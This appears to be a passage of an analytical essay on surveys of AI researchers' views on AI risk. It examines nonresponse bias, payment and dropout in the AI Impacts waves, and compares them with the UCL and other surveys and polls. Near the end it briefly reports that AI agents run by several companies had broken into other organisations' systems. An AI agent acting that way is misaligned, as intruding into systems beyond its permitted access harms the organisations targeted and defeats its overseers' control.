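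Either result would help with a more basic problem, which is that nobody yet knows how much the long-run answers change from year to year when the survey stays the same. Among the published waves, only those of 2016 and 2022 share both their venues and the order of their opening questions, and they are six years apart.

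## Who answered: payment, dropping out and refusal

AI Impacts got answers from about 17% of the researchers it invited in 2022 and 15% of those it invited in 2023. These similar rates don't show that the two groups of respondents were equally typical of the field. The share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and a modest change in which researchers replied could have produced that whole fall with little change in the response rate.

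### How a change in who replies can look like a change of mind

Suppose the true share was 38% in both years, and call those authors worried. In 2022 they were one and a half times as likely to answer as everyone else, and in 2023 they were no more likely. This is what would happen to every 1,000 invitations:

| | Worried authors | Other authors | Everyone | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited in either year | 380 | 620 | 1,000 | 38% |
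| Answered in 2022 | 81 (21%) | 89 (14%) | 170 (17%) | 48% |
| Answered in 2023 | 57 (15%) | 93 (15%) | 150 (15%) | 38% |

In this example, nearly four out of five worried authors ignore the survey even in 2022, so not replying is ordinary behavior. The ten-point fall comes almost entirely from 24 fewer worried authors per thousand replying in 2023.

The formula for nonresponse bias gives the same result. In the 2022 row, 48% of the people who answered are worried, compared with 36% of those who did not, so the bias is 0.83 × (48 − 36), or about 10 points. In the 2023 row, the two percentages are equal, so the bias is zero, although almost the same proportion of people (0.85) did not answer.

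Trends are easier to analyze using odds, the number of worried people for each one who isn't. If worried people are k times as likely to answer as others, the odds among respondents are k times the true odds. The odds among respondents were 0.92 in 2022, 1.5 times the 0.61 found in 2023. If opinion did not change, k must have been 1.5 times as large in 2022 as in 2023. It could have fallen from 1.5 to 1, from 3 to 2, or from 1 to two thirds.

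Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the same kind of reasoning to the level of concern in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), the post that announced the 2023 results. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, Christiano wrote, a reported 40% would really be about 20% (more precisely, 18%). Christiano found a threefold effect implausible and would have been surprised even by a twofold one. If views on AI risk could double the response rate to a survey about "progress in AI", Christiano argued, many other opinions and traits should have effects just as large, and they can't all have effects that large. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and Christiano guessed that opinion matters no more than that, so 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

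Christiano also expected nonresponse to distort comparisons over time less than it distorts the level, which is right if k stays the same. If k were 3 in both years, the true shares would be 24% and 17%, still a clear fall. But Christiano considered a factor of 1.5 acceptable when measuring the level, and a factor that size in only one of the two years would be enough to produce the 2022–2023 trend.

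Two other results suggest that it was not quite that simple. The first is the 2022 mean, which was 14%. On the earlier assumption that 2023 respondents below 10% averaged 2% and the rest about 20%, raising the worried share of that sample to 48% lifts the overall mean only from 9% to about 11%. A mean of 14% would also require people with very high estimates to have been more willing to answer in 2022 than people who were only moderately worried.

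The second is the extinction questions. If people who gave at least 10% on those questions had also been 1.5 times as likely to answer in 2022, the 2022 means should have been about 3 points higher than the 2023 means. But the pooled mean barely changed, with a 95% interval of about 3 points either way, so a factor of 1.5 only just fits the data. A factor of 1.25 would fit comfortably, and it would raise a true 38% to 43%, accounting for about half of the fall.

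### What a higher response rate would buy

A commenter called lilly argued in the same thread that a 15% response rate is too low to rule out serious bias, and pointed out that leading medical journals ask for 60% or more. Grace and colleagues reply that 15% is ordinary for a large survey of experts. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate was around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

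An ordinary response rate is not evidence that a survey is accurate. Even a high rate only reduces the largest possible error from nonresponse. If 15% of people answer and 38% of those are worried, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on the other 85%. If 60% answer, with the same share worried, the range is 23% to 63%. Both ranges are far too wide to establish a ten-point trend.

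Nonresponse rarely biases real surveys as much as it could in the worst case. In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva pooled 59 studies that had some independent information about nonrespondents. They found that a survey's response rate was a poor predictor of its bias, and that bias could differ a great deal between questions in the same survey. A change in who replied could therefore, in principle, have affected answers to the long-run question but not to the extinction questions, though it is harder to see why it would when the questions are so similar.

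### Payment

Anything that changes people's reasons for answering, such as payment, can change k. Someone who takes a survey for the $50 needn't care about its subject. Christiano defended the 2023 survey on these grounds, arguing that the more payment drives participation, the less people's opinions can affect who answers, though payment may attract more academics and junior staff.

In 2023 AI Impacts tested payment on a small scale first. On 11 October it invited two groups, each with 5% of its addresses, or about 1,000 people. It offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a "substantially higher" rate, so AI Impacts offered the reward to everyone, including the unpaid group, and invited the remaining 90% on 15 October.

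Grace and colleagues don't report the two rates or, more importantly here, whether the paid and unpaid groups gave different answers. If the unpaid respondents were clearly more worried, that would be direct evidence that payment reduces k. But the pilot was probably too small to settle this. The unpaid condition lasted only a few days, and with a hundred answers in each group, the standard error of the difference between their 10% shares would be about 7 points.

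Whether any of this bears on the trend depends on what AI Impacts paid in 2022, and neither its 2022 results page nor the journal article gives an amount. The change to $50 could explain a fall in k if AI Impacts paid nothing in 2022, but not if it paid about the same. The comments help only a little. When lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each, Grace replied that the team had tried $100 "last year" and that "if anything it lowered the response rate." Grace gave no numbers and did not name the wave, and lilly found the result hard to believe.

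Payment clearly increased participation in the pilot, yet the 2023 survey as a whole had a slightly lower response rate than the 2022 survey. The 2022 survey stayed open for more than seven weeks, while most people in 2023 had nine days, and the 2023 list included authors from new venues. Either difference could have hidden an effect of payment. People in 2022 may also have received something for taking part.

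A larger experiment could measure the bias. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50. If that group responded at twice the usual rate and gave the same answers as the others, it would be hard to argue that reluctant people hold very different views from eager ones.

### Dropping out

People who start a survey but don't finish it can also distort its results. The share of respondents who finished rose from 73% in the 2022 wave to 95% in the 2023 wave, a much larger change than in the response rate.

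| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at least part of the survey | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answered the long-run question | 559 (76%) | 2,704 (97%) |
| Finished | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |
| Share who gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Same, if everyone missing would have answered below 10% | 36% | 37% |
| Same, if everyone missing would have answered 10% or more | 61% | 40% |

The last two rows give the missing people as a share of everyone who answered anything. In 2022, 48% of 559 is about 268 people, which is 36% of 738. If everyone who left early was unworried, there was no fall between the two waves. The 2023 figure is less uncertain, because it must lie between 37% and 40%.

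These bounds assume that AI Impacts meant to ask everyone the long-run question in 2022, rather than only a random subset, as with many other questions. Grace and colleagues write that all participants received it, which is consistent with more people answering the question (559) than finishing the survey (536). If AI Impacts had assigned it to, say, four fifths of the sample, many of those who finished would never have seen it, and the number of answers should have been well below 536.

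The worst case is far-fetched, since it requires all 179 missing people to be unworried. But if people who left were half as likely as those who stayed to put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, the corrected shares would be about 42% in 2022 and 37.5% in 2023, which would remove about half of the ten-point fall. An effect of this size would have raised the 2022 extinction means by less than 2 points, so it is consistent with the steady answers to those questions.

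The people who dropped out of the 2022 survey may have been less worried than those who finished, and when they left is suggestive. The questions about when AI would reach various milestones came first, and 711 people answered them. Only 559 answered the later long-run question, and 536 finished the survey. Most of those who gave up had therefore done so by the time they reached the long-run question, in a stretch that included the questions about an intelligence explosion. Researchers who think an intelligence explosion is science fiction might have quit there, but so might researchers who were tired of estimating probabilities for the milestones.

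The public 2022 data might allow a partial check, because many of the people who dropped out answered some questions first. If they gave much lower odds of an intelligence explosion than those who finished, that would suggest sceptics were more likely to drop out. Their answers about timing would be weaker evidence, since researchers with similar timelines can still disagree about the danger.

In the FAQ, Grace answers the question of whether dropouts biased the results with an unqualified "No". This is well supported for 2023. Grace supposes that the least concerned 5% of people left before the end and that the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question, and shows that the median would still be 5%. The support is weaker for the long-run question in 2022. If the 179 missing people had all answered 0%, the median would be the answer only a third of the way up the actual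 answers, ranked from lowest to highest. A quarter of respondents gave 0%, so the median would be above zero, but it might be 1% or 2% instead of 5%.

Grace also argues that the low dropout rate is evidence about people who never started. If many researchers avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, others should have quit on reaching those questions, and in 2023 hardly anyone did. This is sensible, although the $50 payment also gave people a reason to continue past questions they disliked. By the same reasoning, the 2022 survey, which a quarter of respondents quit, is more likely to have missed such researchers, and that makes the two waves less comparable.

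### People who declined

AI Impacts tries to keep researchers' opinions from affecting who takes part by saying little in its invitations about the survey's contents. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It named some of the team and their affiliations, and linked to earlier surveys. Grace argues that the links revealed little, because the abstract of the 2016 paper is about timelines and extinction comes up only later on the 2022 results page. However, the second point of that page's summary mentions extinction. Recipients who followed the links could learn more in 2023 than in 2022, when the invitation linked only to the 2016 survey.

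Some people did decline because of the survey's contents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part after reading the 2023 questions. Dietterich thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and objected to having to assume that HLMI will exist. Refusals like this bias a survey, since Dietterich's answers would presumably have been on the low side.

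Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because Mitchell doesn't generally do extra work for strangers who send emails. That reason isn't itself about risk, but Mitchell suspected that it skews surveys towards junior people, who get less email or are keen to be heard. Mitchell also criticised the sampling frame, because AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. Their omission may well affect the level of concern, but AI Impacts left them out in 2022 as well, so it doesn't help to explain the fall.

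The respondents included at least one critic of the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took it and later regretted doing so. He told Scientific American that the survey encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction".

In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, about 15% of those who opened it. Some may have refused for reasons like Dietterich's, but according to the FAQ, they could see at most three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentions extinction. If all of them, and everyone who dropped out later, had put the chance of disaster below 10%, the 2023 share putting it at 10% or more would be 31%. AI Impacts gives no matching count for 2022.

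In 2024 it added a link for people to explain why they were not taking part. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as advocacy for slowing AI progress. Even if those twelve were typical of nonrespondents, two out of twelve is compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 48%. Grace considers 10% possible but unlikely, and says the effect would be small anyway, which seems right. If 10% of nonrespondents in 2023 stayed away because of their opinions, all of them were unworried, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the true share of worried researchers would be 35% instead of 38%. But as Grace acknowledges, people who said they had no time might have found it if they had been more concerned.

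AI Impacts has now published the results of that wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace says in the FAQ that the team wrote to tens of thousands of people. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 8% answered, about half the 2023 rate. Anyone comparing the two waves will want to know which researchers stopped answering.

The survey's sponsors may also attract a certain kind of respondent. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Every logo combination got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders, though Grace adds that this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too. Equal response rates also don't rule out bias, since a logo could attract as many worried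 people as it puts off sceptics. Assigning logos at random and comparing the answers as well as the response rates would be a good way to measure the bias, although one participant in the forum discussion *2022 ai expert survey results* claimed there was no good way to determine it.

The survey's fame could have changed who responded between the waves. By October 2023, newspapers had quoted the 2022 results widely, and more recipients must have known what the survey would ask. If this put off people like Dietterich, the 2023 respondents should have been more worried than those of 2022, which makes the fall harder to explain, but the fall is easier to explain if the publicity made sceptics keener to respond. Christiano thought both the mechanism and its direction were unclear.

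### A comparison with people who did not answer

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents in 2023. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, so Mitchell was right that prominent people reply less.

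Differences like these matter only if the groups hold different views, and their views were mostly similar. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both industry and academia. Among researchers with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave that outcome a chance of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. The shortage of people from Asia probably makes the reported level of concern slightly too low, since respondents who had studied there gave higher answers to the extinction questions.

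By a rough calculation, such imbalances can have only a small effect on the results. If 30% of nonrespondents worked in industry, industry researchers would make up about 18% of respondents and 28% of everyone invited. Even if they were ten percentage points less likely than other researchers to put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall share giving that answer by only one point.

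The comparison leaves two gaps in the evidence about the trend. First, Grace and colleagues report nothing similar for 2022, so it is unclear whether the imbalances grew or shrank. There are comparisons for 2016 and 2019, and a participant in the *2022 ai expert survey results* discussion recommended the 2019 one as a model. Second, job titles and citation counts don't measure opinions, so worried researchers within academia or industry may still answer more often than their colleagues.

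The team could compare the opinions of respondents and nonrespondents more directly by checking their names against the lists of signatories to the two public letters of 2023. If, for example, 3% of respondents and 2% of nonrespondents had signed the statement on extinction risk, that would give some indication of k. Running the same check on the people invited in 2022 would show whether k had changed. Signatures are rare, so the samples would need to be much larger than 369 and 589, but matching names against a list is quick.

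### People who had thought little about the subject

Grace's main reply to the charge of bias is that the result doesn't depend on enthusiasts. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines, and the median on the extinction questions was still 5% among those who had thought about the subject little or very little. People in that second group are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey to promote the subject.

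This is a strong argument against the idea that activists created the 5% median. It can also set a minimum for the share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. If all of the 10.3% did so, and AI Impacts removed them, 31% of the remaining respondents would still have done so. The argument is less useful against the opposite problem, that sceptics may not take the survey. Dietterich has evidently thought about these questions at length, so he would not have been in the low-thought group.

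The argument also covers only 2023. For enthusiasts to account for the higher share in 2022, that sample would have needed about 90 extra people certain to answer 10% or more. They would have made up 16% of everyone who answered the long-run question, which is more than the entire group who reported a great deal of thought in 2023. A direct test would compare only the people in each wave who had thought little about the subject. If the share of them answering 10% or more also fell by ten points, a loss of enthusiasts could not be the reason.

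A faulty table in Grace and colleagues' appendix should not be used as evidence here. It reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the issue gave answers above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If that were right, every extra ten percentage points of highly engaged people in a sample would raise the overall share above 10% by almost four points. But the table contradicts the medians and doesn't fit the survey's counts. Its percentages imply about 1,000 answers above 10% among the 1,113 people who had thought a lot and the 621 who had thought little. The whole survey had only about 1,030 answers of 10% or higher, which would leave no more than about 30 among the remaining 970 respondents.

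In the table's other row, 68% of those who had thought less and 41% of those who had thought more gave "extremely good" a chance above 10%, which is also inconsistent with the two groups' medians of 10% and 15%. Swapping the columns would fix that row but not the 71%. Anyone who needs the correct figures would need to calculate them from the anonymised answers.

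## Surveys by other teams, read as if they continued the series

Other teams that survey AI researchers rarely use the questions that AI Impacts repeats from wave to wave. People still compare those teams' results with the AI Impacts figures as if they all belonged to one series.

### Three per cent of people, and a probability of five per cent

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, which they define as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, writes "Our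 survey suggests not".

A reader who knows the AI Impacts median of 5% might think that concern has fallen, or that one of the surveys must be wrong. But the 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is a probability, the one that the middle respondent gave for an "extremely bad" outcome. The same hundred researchers could produce both numbers:

| Researchers | Probability they give to "extremely bad" | What worries them most |
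|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1% | Misinformation, hype or bias |
| 20 | 5% | Jobs or privacy |
| 35 | 15% | Misuse or concentrated power |
| 3 | 75% | Existential risk |

In this invented group of a hundred, the median probability is 5%, the mean is 9%, and 38 people answer 10% or more. All three figures match AI Impacts' 2023 results on its long-run question. If the UCL team asked the same people its question, 3% would name existential risk.

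The 35 people in the third row aren't necessarily inconsistent. A smoker can put the chance of lung cancer at 15% and still worry most about the rent because it is due this week. The median estimate and the share naming existential risk can also change independently. If everyone in the first row raised their estimate from 1% to 8%, the median would rise to 8%, but the share naming existential risk would stay at 3%.

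The UCL survey shows that the share of researchers who name a harm as their top worry reveals little about how concerned they are about it. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 77% ticked misinformation on a list of harms and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. When respondents gave their top worry in their own words, only 8.8% of those who answered named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy. The 3.4% for extinction is no better evidence that researchers don't care about extinction than the 8.8% is that they don't care about misinformation.

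The share also depends on how finely the team sorted the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues list 50 categories, and the largest, malicious use, has only 10.6%. Existential risk comes sixteenth. Separate categories cover "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). An answer could fall into as many as three categories, so the shares may overlap, but these five categories together cover between 4% and 12% of the answers. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. A researcher who wrote about terrorists designing a virus with AI would presumably count under malicious use, although AI Impacts' general extinction question covers that scenario too.

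Even "most worried" is a little too strong. The percentages in the list add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into about 1.4 categories, and some of the 3.4% may have named another worry in the same answer.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance when asked for a number. In the free-text answers to the 2024 UCL survey, at most about 12% of respondents mentioned anything in that area unprompted. Perhaps researchers hold these probabilities but rarely dwell on them, or perhaps many of them had no number in mind until they were asked for one. The UCL answers are compatible with both explanations.

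Part of the contrast may arise because AI Impacts tells everyone to assume that HLMI will exist, while the UCL question assumes nothing about future systems. Among the roughly half of UCL respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the roughly one quarter who thought it wasn't. The assumption matters, but the share is small even among people who accept something like it.

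### Two ways to recruit researchers

The surveys also reached different people. The UCL team built its list from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and found 165,226 authors.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 5 to 24 October | 20 June to 22 July |
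| List | Authors at six venues in 2022 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, 2020 to early 2024 |
| Invited | 18,459, everyone with a working address | 99,516, chosen at random |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |
| Payment | $50 | None |

In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares its 15% response rate with a rate of 4% for the UCL survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues report as 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, but 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, while 4% includes only the people in the final analysis. The AI Impacts figure is calculated on a third basis, which includes partial answers. When the two surveys are compared at the same stage, whichever stage that is, the UCL rate is less than half the AI Impacts rate.

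O'Donovan and colleagues defend their response rate by pointing to a similar survey of AI scientists that got 8%. They concede that some self-selection is likely but, unlike AI Impacts in 2023, they don't report comparing respondents with people who ignored the invitation. This is one of the weaknesses Grace lists in the FAQ.

Grace also objects that the team chose the survey population itself and that the choice isn't transparent. That seems too harsh a description of the 2026 paper, which names the four categories and the dates, and explains that the team picked the invited authors at random from its list. O'Donovan and colleagues do call their approach "purposive, convenience sampling", which makes it sound less systematic than it was. The larger issue for a comparison is that the list includes scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Three quarters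 of the respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and the rest said somewhat, slightly or not at all.

Grace also complains that the UCL team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. Of 5,318 surveys recorded as complete, the team kept 4,260, which leaves out 1,058. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. It is more likely that the software sent people who clicked "no" straight to the end and recorded them as finished than that a thousand researchers refused consent and then filled in the whole questionnaire. If so, the team didn't throw away a fifth of its data, and the true completion rate was about 4%.

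None of this changes the 3% much. If researchers whose main worry was existential risk were only half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be a little under 7%, still a small minority. A low response rate is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but the figure is low mainly because respondents could choose only one worry.

Question order could also have affected the 3%. Half of AI Impacts' 2023 sample rated a list of risks before the long-run question. In the UCL survey, the free-text question was number 2.2, in a block on risks that also contained the lists of harms. If the lists came first, people who had just ticked misinformation and cybercrime would have had those words in mind when they wrote their answers. The UCL team published its full questionnaire separately, so anyone who wants to use the 3% can check the order.

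O'Donovan and colleagues mainly criticise AI Impacts for the kind of question it asks. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. In their view, this "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers" and leaves no room for people to frame the risk differently. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey.

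The point about diversity is weak, since the spread of the AI Impacts answers shows plenty of disagreement. The point about uncertainty is better. A researcher who has studied the problem for years and one who is guessing can both answer 5%, and the results don't distinguish them. AI Impacts' different wordings don't solve this, because all of them ask for a percentage.

Grace argues in the FAQ that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already guessing about the future, and Grace would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Grace adds that the survey also has a more modest use, because the answers disprove the frequent claim that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. Grace also agrees that the forecasts are rough and unreliable, so the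 two teams disagree less about this than their criticisms of each other suggest.

The surveys' results are more similar where their questions are more similar. Malicious use is the most common worry in the UCL survey, and in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more respondents expressed "extreme" concern about it than about an AI system with badly set goals.

### "Plausible" has no number attached

In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language) agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". Like the UCL 3%, this figure is a share of respondents, but it is easier to confuse with an AI Impacts result because AI Impacts also reports the share of respondents who gave disaster at least a 10% chance (48% in 2022, 38% in 2023).

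Nobody knows what probability "plausible" stands for, so the 36% can't show whether language researchers were calmer than their colleagues, who gave the 48% from the same year, or whether views had changed by the following year, when the figure was 38%. The answers AI Impacts collected in 2023 show how heavily the result depends on the cut-off. About 58% of those respondents would have called an "extremely bad" outcome plausible if the word meant a probability of at least 5%, compared with 38% if it meant at least 10% and only one in ten if it meant at least 25%.

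The events differ too. An all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so it is less severe than extinction. That should make agreement more common, though the limit to this century should make it less common. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so the closeness of 36% and 38% may be a coincidence.

Some respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war. As IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes* reports, they wrote that they would have agreed with a less extreme version, and Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% underestimates how many are "seriously concerned about negative impacts of AI systems". That is a sensible inference about concern in general, but it doesn't mean that more than 36% thought a catastrophe on that scale was plausible.

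Levels of agreement can vary widely depending on the statement respondents are given. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Quoting only one figure would make the group look either alarmed or dismissive.

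### From 35% to more than half

The newest and most tempting comparison is between two findings on slowing AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and 35% chose a slower rate. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

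The UCL survey adds a point in between. In 2024, according to Tech Brew, four in ten of its respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. The resulting figures of 35%, 40% and over 50% rise steadily, but they come from three different questions.

The middle figure is the easiest to challenge, because a researcher who is happy with the current speed can disagree with "as quickly as possible" without wanting anyone to slow down. In 2023 that researcher would not have been among the 35%.

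One important difference between the 2023 question and the 2026 result is that Grace and colleagues asked what would make people feel optimistic, while favouring a slowdown is a position on what should happen. A researcher might feel most hopeful about a slower world and still oppose a slowdown because they expect rival companies or countries to ignore it. Another might have no strong feelings about the ideal pace but support a slowdown as a precaution.

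The 2023 question was also about AI progress in general, while the 2026 result concerns frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. Someone who wants faster progress in medical imaging but a halt to building ever larger general-purpose models could reasonably ask for more speed in the 2023 survey and less in the 2026 one.

The meaning of "slower" also depends on how fast AI is advancing when the question is asked. A researcher who has always wanted AI to advance at its 2023 pace would have had no reason to ask for slower progress in 2023. If the field was moving twice as fast by 2026, the same researcher would now want it to slow down, without having changed their mind. This would be a real change in how many people want a slowdown, and a repeat of the 2023 question would detect it too, but it would be a mistake to describe it as researchers becoming more cautious.

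Polls of the public suggest how much survey results can vary with question wording. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026, each with its own question. The share of American adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Some of that 22-point spread may come from the polls' dates or methods, though all five covered the same country in the same year. A gap of fifteen or twenty points between two surveys of researchers, taken three years apart with different questions, could likewise come from wording.

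The sample could matter as much as the wording. "AI researchers" can mean authors at six leading venues, as in the 2023 survey, or a group with many more people who work on AI safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, safety researchers averaged about 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while the averages for academics and engineers were between 3.2 and 3.6. Suppose 35% of ordinary authors and 90% of safety researchers favour slowing down. A sample in which three in ten people work on safety would then give

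0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 90% = 51.5%

which is more than half, with ordinary authors exactly where they were in 2023.

Whether anything like this happened depends on who ran the November survey, whom they invited, how many replied and what the question was. The one-line result that more than half favour slowing or stopping omits these details. It also merges two very different positions, wanting labs to move more carefully and wanting them to stop. The original questionnaire is a better starting point for anyone who plans to quote the figure as part of a trend.

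A real rise is still quite plausible. By the autumn of 2026, Hendrix recounts, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a more moderate pace. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement calling on the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". But the signatures don't show how many people declined to sign, and someone can want the ability to slow down without favouring a slowdown now. To find out how far researchers' views have moved since 2023, a team would have to ask authors at the same six venues the 2023 question again.
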